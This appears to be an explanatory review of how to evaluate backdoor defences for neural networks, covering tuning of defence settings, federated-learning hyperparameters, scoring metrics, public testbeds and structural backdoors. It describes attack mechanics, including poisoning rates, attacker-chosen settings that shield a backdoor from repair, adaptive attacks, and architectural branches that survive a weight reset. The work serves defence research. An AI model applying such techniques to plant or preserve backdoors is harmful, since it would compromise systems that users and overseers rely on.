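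Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different settings, including the learning rate, the batch size (the number of images per training step), the starting weights and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). They found models in which the backdoor neurons also responded to clean images, so fine-pruning did not remove them early. The repair reduced the ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%, while CA fell from 97.9% to 97.2%. The trigger and the task were unchanged, so changing the attacker's training settings was enough to defeat the defence.

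Veldanda and Garg recommend treating the choice of settings as a game, in which researchers optimise the attacker's settings to defeat the defence and then the defence's settings in response. This could lead to more robust defaults. But researchers still have to decide which attacks to include, and a defender may face one they left out.

### Averaging over several settings

A defender who cannot identify the best setting can use several and combine the results. Suppose they repair three copies of the model with the Blended backdoor, using learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the copies have attack success rates of 2.6%, 15.2% and 29.3%. The defender counts an attack as successful only if at least two copies give the attacker's label.

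If the copies fail independently, at least two of them fail together on 5.4% of triggered images. If the weaker copies fail on every image where a stronger one does, the combined ASR is 15.2%. The actual ASR would probably be closer to 15.2%, since all three copies come from the same backdoored model. Both figures fall between the ASRs of the best and worst of the three settings.

Averaging relies on most of the settings working. That is plausible if a wide range of settings works, but not for a pruning threshold that works only within a narrow range. If most copies keep the backdoor, they give the same wrong answer on inputs with the trigger and win the vote. The defender also has to run every copy on every input.

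A method that works well over a wide range of settings would be better. Lin and colleagues varied the share of neurons their repair selects from 1% to 90%, and the share of weights it sets to zero from 40% to 80%. The ASR stayed very low almost everywhere in these ranges, which they attribute to the fine-tuning that follows. The learning rate of that fine-tuning still has to be right, however.

### Tuning on a practice backdoor

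A defender who plants a practice backdoor can measure its ASR at every setting, but the results for the four learning rates show how much the choice of practice trigger matters. Suppose the defender chooses the learning rate with the highest CA among those that keep the practice ASR below 5%. If they practise with a BadNets patch, they will choose 0.001, which would leave a real Blended backdoor with an ASR of 15%. If they practise with Blended, they will choose 0.01, which left all eight attacks with an ASR of about 5% or less.

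Blended is a better practice trigger than a patch for other repairs too. Lin and colleagues compared their method with eight others on CIFAR-10, and Blended was the hardest attack for six of them. Wu and colleagues found that most defences easily removed BadNets but did poorly against Blended on all four of their datasets. A defender who can practise on only one backdoor should therefore not choose a patch, although it is the simplest to make. Settings that work against Blended may still fail against a trigger that is harder to remove, such as Narcissus.

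How the defender plants the practice backdoor may also matter. A defender with a finished model would normally fine-tune a copy on a few poisoned images. A backdoor added this way could be easier to remove than one learned during the original training, in which case the chosen setting would be too weak for the real backdoor.

Abad and colleagues found that the attack success rate after a defence can vary widely between identical runs, so a defender who does only one practice run per setting could choose the wrong one. Testing four settings on three practice triggers with five repeats takes 60 repairs, which is feasible for a small image classifier but would need a lot of compute for a large model.

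Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov try to avoid guessing the trigger by practising with a backdoor that should be easier to learn than any realistic one. They use it to tune the ordinary settings of training, such as the learning rate and batch size, so that the model resists backdoors without a separate defence. The practice trigger is a random pattern that covers 5% of the input. The procedure is:

1. Find settings that give good clean accuracy.
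2. Train models with more and more practice poison, and find the poisoning rate at which the practice ASR is halfway between its lowest and highest values. This rate is the resistance point.
3. Poison the training data at twice that rate, and search for settings that combine high CA with a low practice ASR.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

On CIFAR-10, the first resistance point was 0.006%, or three images out of 50,000. The search in step 3 then uses about six.

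If the search tool accepts only one objective, the user can maximise

α · CA − (1 − α) · practice ASR

Someone willing to give up 3 points of CA for a 100-point reduction in ASR would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97. Suppose one configuration has a CA of 94% and a practice ASR of 90%, and another has a CA of 92% and a practice ASR of 10%. Their scores are 88.5 and 88.9, so the search selects the second, whose CA is 2 points lower and whose practice ASR is 80 points lower.

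The argument for using such a large trigger is that an attacker would gain nothing from it, because adversarial patches covering 2–10% of an image can already mislead ordinary models without any poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore expect a real attacker to use a smaller or subtler trigger, which takes more poisoned examples to learn. The argument from size alone does not cover a faint picture spread over the whole image. However, their measurements on CIFAR-10 showed that attacks designed to be stealthy or complex had higher resistance points than the practice backdoor, which partly fills this gap.

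They report that the new settings made models three to five times as resistant to several types of attack, with only a slight loss of accuracy. If this applied to the practice backdoor on CIFAR-10, the attacker would need about 9 to 15 poisoned images instead of three. That would make the attack harder for someone who has to create a fake account for every few images, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who can poison 1% of the dataset, or 500 images.

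Clean accuracy alone cannot guide the search for resistant settings. In an analysis of the CIFAR-10 results, the choice of optimiser had an importance of 0.36 for clean accuracy but only 0.05 for the practice backdoor. Resistant settings may also harm performance on rare classes, because they can stop a model learning from a handful of unusual genuine images as well as from a handful of poisoned ones.

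Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave the tuning of a defence's settings to future work, and their argument does not easily extend to it. If a defence is meant to stop a model from learning a backdoor, the cautious choice is to tune it against the backdoor that is easiest to learn. A repair has to remove a backdoor that the model has already learned, so the cautious choice is to tune it against the one that is hardest to remove. These can differ: the BadNets patch, for example, is easy to learn but usually also easy to remove. Nobody can be sure which possible backdoor is hardest to remove, so a defender who tunes a repair still has to guess.

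### When ordinary training settings act as a defence

Ordinary training settings matter even more in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. A malicious participant can poison their data and also choose their own training settings. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) examines how the honest participants' settings affect such an attacker's success.

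Lachnit and Karame first reviewed 15 papers on attacks and found little consistency in how researchers had chosen the honest participants' settings. For A3FL, a strong attack, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the attack success rate after the attack was about 42% lower, and the backdoor faded up to 79% sooner. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

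A simplified calculation explains part of this. Suppose 10% of participants are malicious, and their gradients are as large as the honest ones but point in exactly the opposite direction. The honest participants' effect on the model is then proportional to 0.9 times their learning rate, and the attacker's to 0.1 times the malicious learning rate. To outweigh the honest updates, the attacker needs a learning rate more than nine times as high. If the honest participants raise their rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the attacker needs more than 4.5 instead of 0.45. Rates that high can make training collapse, which also destroys the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame add that large steps help a model generalise instead of memorising small groups of examples.

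In tests on CIFAR-10 with four recent attacks, raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the attacker's highest achievable attack success rate by 4 points for A3FL and by 32 to 52 points for the other three. Increasing the number of passes over the local data from 2 to 20 reduced it by 13 to 62 points.

From 24 combinations, Lachnit and Karame recommended a learning rate of 0.15, ten local passes and a batch size of 32, with common values for the remaining settings. The table compares these settings with those in the original papers, using the pairs of attack and server-side defence that the two researchers selected as giving the best trade-offs. The attackers facing the recommended settings adjusted their own in response.

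| Attack and server-side defence | ASR, original settings | ASR, recommended settings | CA, original | CA, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, FoolsGold | 95.0% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Chameleon, none | 72.3% | 12.3% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| FCBA, FoolsGold | 39.4% | 23.5% | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| DarkFed, Bulyan | 11.2% | 11.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% |

These figures are averages while the attack was under way. Better settings almost eliminated Chameleon without any defence, since random guessing among ten classes would give an ASR of 10%, but A3FL still succeeded on 73% of triggered images. Its ASR fell much further once the attacker had left, from 65.0% to 19.9%.

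There is weaker evidence that these settings are a good general choice. Lachnit and Karame chose them using the same four attacks they report results for, so a different attack might do better against these settings. They tested only image classifiers, although the learning rate had a similar effect in two other CNNs and on Tiny ImageNet.

The new settings also need more computation than the paper suggests. The model reached a CA of 80% in 164 rounds instead of 247, which the paper cites as evidence of little or no extra computation. But each participant now makes ten passes over their data per round instead of two, so the total rises from 494 passes to 1,640.

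Lachnit and Karame point out that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume the attacker trains with the defender's settings and does not react to them. This assumption is reasonable when one organisation trains the model and the attacker can only contribute data, because the attacker has no learning rate to adjust. In federated learning, the server announces the settings and the attacker can respond. Someone who downloads a finished model is in a weaker position than either of these defenders, because the attacker may have chosen all the training settings. Veldanda and Garg found with the sunglasses trigger that this choice can protect a backdoor from a later repair.

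## Testing a claim that a defence is general

Designers sometimes claim that a defence is general after a few similar tests. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, for example, cites consistent results on three networks and two datasets as evidence of strong generalisation. The networks, ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18 and a small WideResNet, are all CNNs from one family. In this comparison, the first two classify CIFAR-10 and the WideResNet classifies German road signs, so the dataset and the network change together.

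A defence can fail even against the kind of trigger it was designed for. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested Neural Cleanse on a small fixed patch. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four deep CNNs and two datasets. Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight pairs.

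They also proved that Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with two classes. Suppose the smallest masks for the classes have sizes a and b, with a < b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The median distance is therefore also (b − a)/2, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.48, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2.

### A test procedure

A useful test tries to make the claim fail:

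1. State which attacks the defence should stop, and what the defender has.
2. Fix every setting, or the rule for choosing it, before seeing any test results.
3. Keep at least one whole family of architectures and one whole type of trigger out of development.
4. Measure the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) of every attacked model before applying the defence.
5. Run the defence on clean models too.
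6. Repeat each condition with new random seeds and a new choice of poisoned images.
7. Let an attacker who knows the defence redesign the backdoor.
8. Report running time and memory, with and without the defence.

The clean models, repeated runs, adaptive attacker and running time come from guidelines by Abad and colleagues. Abad and colleagues also advise testers to choose models, datasets and attacks that differ from one another, instead of just using more of them.

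The claim that a defence "works against any trigger" can't be tested, because no detector can cover every possible attack. A testable claim might be: "Given 500 clean images, this repair removes dirty-label backdoors with patch or blended triggers from image classifiers with 10 to 200 classes, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%." The claim should also state where the clean images come from. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a repair's success can vary substantially with their source.

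The range of poisoning rates matters because the highest rate is not always the hardest to defend against. Wu and colleagues tested rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. As the rate rose, the attack success rate after fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Neural Cleanse tended to rise at first and then fall sharply. Testing only at 10% could therefore miss the rates at which these defences do worst.

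A tester who develops a defence on ResNet-18 and holds out ResNet-34 learns little about whether it works on transformers. Held-out triggers should also differ in where they leave traces. According to Abad and colleagues, the Adap-Blend attack is hard to detect in a model's features but not in the pixels, WaNet is hard to detect in the pixels but not in the features, and Grond is hard to detect in the pixels, features and weights. Only 9 of the 183 papers they surveyed measured how well the attacks were hidden.

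A test set is no longer held out once the designers use its results to change their defence. In the TrojAI programme, teams could submit a detector for scoring on a hidden test set about every 12 hours and use the score to adjust it. Reese and colleagues explain that the organisers therefore kept another hidden set to measure overfitting. A small research group could ask a colleague to train the held-out models and reveal the results only once.

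**Checking the attack.** The same attack can have very different effects on two architectures. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Abad and colleagues, the Blended attack had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99% on an undefended vision transformer (ViT) and 37% on an undefended VGG-19. An ASR of 37% after a defence would therefore be a large improvement on the ViT but no improvement on VGG-19. Blended also lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy from 72% to 54%, a drop the model's owner might well have noticed.

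Testers shouldn't discard every weak attack, though. Pang, Zhang and colleagues found in *TROJANZOO* that defences that filter inputs are more likely to catch attacks with a high success rate, so a test that includes only near-perfect attacks could make these defences look better than they are.

Detectors need to be tested on clean models as well as backdoored ones. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models (38%), but in two of those three cases it also flagged the clean model with the same architecture and dataset. A tester needs 59 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

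The clean models also need to be realistic. Reese and colleagues report that detectors often flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors, so the organisers had to make the models as accurate as possible. The organisers also put triggers on images from classes that the backdoor did not affect, so that a model could not learn to react to the patch alone.

Repeated runs need to vary which images are poisoned as well as the random seed. Wu and colleagues note that an attack's success often fluctuates with the choice of images, and they found that this choice matters more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the results as well as the mean. Five runs can reveal a large difference between two conditions, but they can't establish that a defence is reliable, because even if it succeeds in all five, its true failure rate could be as high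 as 45%.

Pang and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested were ineffective against adaptive attacks, although combining complementary defences helped considerably. One of their attacks, IMC, optimises the trigger and the model together and can also optimise for evading a defence. A backdoor redesigned to evade a defence must also work on an undefended model, because otherwise its failure isn't evidence that the defence works.

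After a repair, the tester can also check how easily the backdoor comes back. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors that seemed gone were quickly recovered or reactivated. For example, the tester can fine-tune the repaired model on a few triggered images and see whether it learns the backdoor faster than a clean model does.

The tester should time the defence on clean and backdoored models. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on clean models and others ran more slowly. The total should include the time needed for any tuning or extra models. Memory can also be a limit, since some of their runs failed after using more than 300 GB.

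### Why one score misleads

Wu and colleagues combine ASR and CA in the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in CA) + 1] / 2

It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. TrojAI used a different score for repairs, called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in ASR / ASR before) × (CA after / CA before)

Suppose a backdoored model has an ASR of 100% and a CA of 70%:

| Defence | ASR after | CA after | DER | Fidelity |
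|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Destructive | 0% | 5% | 0.675 | 0.07 |
| Leaky | 90% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Good | 5% | 66% | 0.955 | 0.90 |

For the destructive defence, DER is (1 − 0.65 + 1) / 2 = 0.675, which ranks this ruined model above both the leaky defence and no defence. A defence that left CA at 70% and ASR at 65% would also score 0.675, so a reader who saw only the score could not tell a useless classifier from an accurate one with a working backdoor.

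The highest possible DER also depends on the attack. If the ASR is 20% before the defence is applied, even a perfect defence scores no more than 0.6. Average DERs from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the attacks were equally strong.

Fidelity avoids this problem by dividing by the original ASR, and it penalises the destructive defence heavily. It is less strict when random guessing gets a fair number of answers right. For language models, TrojAI replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. One team's repair left the models with an average MMLU score of 25.1% but still had a fidelity of 0.30. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and an MMLU score of 57.8%.

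Robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their correct class, helps to separate these cases. A destructive defence can have an ASR of zero, but its robust accuracy will be very low. Wu and colleagues found that defences recovered the correct class less often on datasets with more classes, so a low ASR on Tiny ImageNet may hide more errors than the same ASR on CIFAR-10.

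Even ASR and CA together can miss serious damage. Song and colleagues applied a repair called D3 to a CIFAR-100 model with a sample-specific backdoor. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall CA rose by 0.72 points, yet the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy in each of three runs. A loss of that size in one of 100 classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel it.

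For each class c, Song and colleagues define the loss as

D_c = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair)

They recommend reporting the largest D_c and a summary of the other large losses. Checking only the attacker's target class would miss some of the damage, because they found that other classes also lost accuracy and that the affected classes varied with the repair and the conditions. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the worst of 100 classes may lose a few points by chance, but a loss of about 25 points in three separate runs is too large to be due to chance.

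TrojAI first ranked backdoor detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues say that teams spent significant time adjusting their stated probabilities, so the programme switched to AUROC. But AUROC only measures ranking, and someone with one downloaded model has nothing to rank it against and needs a threshold. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD, a detector with a good AUROC, was not usable for judging a single model. The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate would be more useful to someone checking one model.

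Testers should report the worst result for any combination of architecture and trigger as well as the average, because an attacker who can choose the trigger will look for one that the defence handles badly. The worst of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the defence's weakness, so testers should repeat the test with that architecture and trigger on new models before reporting the result.

### Default settings or equal tuning

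Abad and colleagues call default settings the only fair and realistic option for their comparison. The choice is sensible because many users will run the code as supplied, and defaults keep the tester from favouring one method. They also save a lot of computation.

The objection to comparing defences at their default settings is that the results partly depend on how similar the test is to the designers' own experiments. A new defence has an advantage if its designers chose its defaults on the same datasets and attacks that they use for the comparison, while the older defences run with values chosen for other tests. A poor result may also be weak evidence against the underlying method if nobody has adjusted it to the new model.

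If researchers do tune, Abad and colleagues ask them to put the same effort into each defence, but it is unclear how to measure effort. Twenty trials per defence may cover the single setting of Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) well but barely begin to explore UNICORN's many settings. Equal computing time favours fast methods. A tester who uses the real trigger to choose the settings also gives the defence information that its users won't have.

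The tester could run each defence at its default settings, then again after a fixed amount of tuning on the development attacks. Reporting both results would be more informative than reporting only one. If only the tuned version works on the held-out conditions, users know they will have to tune it. If neither works, the method is probably unsuitable, although a larger search might still find better settings.

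### The available testbeds

Four public testbeds provide much of what is needed to test whether a defence is general. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the four that includes audio.

| Testbed | Data | Architectures | Attacks and triggers | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Mainly images | Two older CNNs, ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 in the main evaluation | 20 attacks: patch, distributed, sample-specific and clean-label | Expanded version published in a journal in 2025; researchers still use its models |
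| TrojanZoo | Images | 5 models | 12 attacks, including two that adapt to defences and one that changes the architecture | Described in 2020, before WaNet and Narcissus |
| TrojAI | Images, text, games and simulated control, cybersecurity | From very small networks to language models with 9 billion parameters | Patches, colour filters, phrases and others | Programme over; final report published in January |
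| BackdoorMBTI | Images, text, audio | 22 models | 17 attacks: 8 for images, 5 for text, 4 for audio | Presented at a conference in August 2025 |

BackdoorBench is the best starting point for comparing image defences across architectures. It implements 32 defences, and its website offers poisoned data and trained models to download. Karayalçin and colleagues used that collection for their 2026 study of ViTs. BackdoorBench's main evaluation pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates. A complete grid would have 15,360 combinations, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492, so anyone who averages the results should check which are missing. None of the benchmark's 20 attacks is triggered by a real object such as sunglasses.

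TrojanZoo has 15 defences and is most useful for its adaptive attacks. BackdoorMBTI has only seven defences but can add poor-quality data and wrong labels, which real datasets often contain. Yu and colleagues found that this noise had little effect on attacks and made defences perform better.

TrojAI is the largest collection, with 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Only 194 are large language models, and the text triggers are words and short phrases, so it is of little use for testing defences against triggers based on style. The programme trained models from scratch where it could. Reese and colleagues explain that detecting backdoors from weights is significantly easier when many models share one pretrained source, because the detector can look for unusual changes from that source. Methods that search for the trigger worked better on models trained from scratch. A test that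 uses only one kind of model could therefore favour one kind of detector.

### Backdoors in the model's structure

These testbeds barely cover structural backdoors, which an attacker builds into a network's design. The attacker might add a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears and then overrides the normal output. The one structural attack in TrojanZoo adds a module that does this. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes BackdoorBench's coverage as limited and says that a 2024 round of TrojAI tested structural backdoors. However, TrojAI's final report describes the programme's backdoors as hidden in the weights and explicitly excludes structural ones.

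Reese and colleagues justify leaving out architectural backdoors by arguing that a buyer can fairly easily compare a model with the published design. This is less reassuring if the buyer relies on people to read the code. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. A malicious compiler can also insert the backdoor when it converts the model for use, after people have checked the original code.

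In the same study, researchers reset all the weights of a network with a structural backdoor and retrained it on clean ImageNet data. The backdoor's attack success rate was still 96.2%, while that of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2% after the same treatment.

A tester can add a structural attack to a comparison by inserting a fixed branch into a standard network, then resetting the weights to confirm that the backdoor survives. Researchers who propose a defence that only prunes or fine-tunes weights should state that it doesn't cover such attacks. A defence that checks the model's structure should examine the converted version that will run, as well as the source code.

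### A smaller test

The successful runs in the study by Abad and colleagues took about an hour and a half each, and more than 170 days in total. With preparation and failed runs, the study used the full annual allocation of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to repeat experiments. Few designers could run a study of this size for every new defence, but a much smaller one can separate the effects of architecture, trigger and settings.

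To test whether a defence is general, researchers can fine-tune one CNN and one ViT, both pretrained on clean data, on CIFAR-100 with three triggers: a patch, a blended picture and a sample-specific pattern. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, most images in the target class are still clean. The researchers can train five models for each of the six combinations of architecture and trigger, using the same sets of poisoned images for both architectures, plus five clean models per architecture.

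Run the defence on all 40 models with settings fixed in advance. Then train one more model for each combination and use the real trigger to find the best of 12 settings that cost no more than three points of clean accuracy. Apply that setting to the five test models. No real defender could tune this way, but it shows whether a suitable setting exists. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

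| ASR after the defence | CNN, fixed settings | CNN, re-tuned | ViT, fixed settings | ViT, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4% | 3% | 45% | 6% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 6% | 88% | 71% |
| Sample-specific | 62% | 58% | 66% | 60% |

Re-tuning fixes the defence's failure against the patch on the ViT, so the settings were the cause. The sample-specific trigger defeats the defence on both architectures, so the trigger itself is the likely cause. The blended picture is a problem only on the ViT, and re-tuning barely helps, which points to the combination of trigger and architecture. A tester who started from the CNN with a patch and changed one thing at a time would not have tested that combination.

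This design needs 46 trained models and 142 runs of the defence: 40 with fixed settings, 72 to search for better ones and 30 to test what the search found. At an hour and a half each, the runs would take about nine days on one processor. Training the models and testing an adaptive attack would add to that time. A designer can save time by starting with the combination most likely to fail, because one clear failure within the stated class is enough to refute the claim.

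The design leaves out the dataset as a factor, although it had the largest effect in Abad and colleagues' experiments. A defence that passes on CIFAR-100 should also be tested on ImageNet-1K before anyone calls it general. Testing on CIFAR-100 first avoids the compute-heavy ImageNet-1K run for defences that fail.
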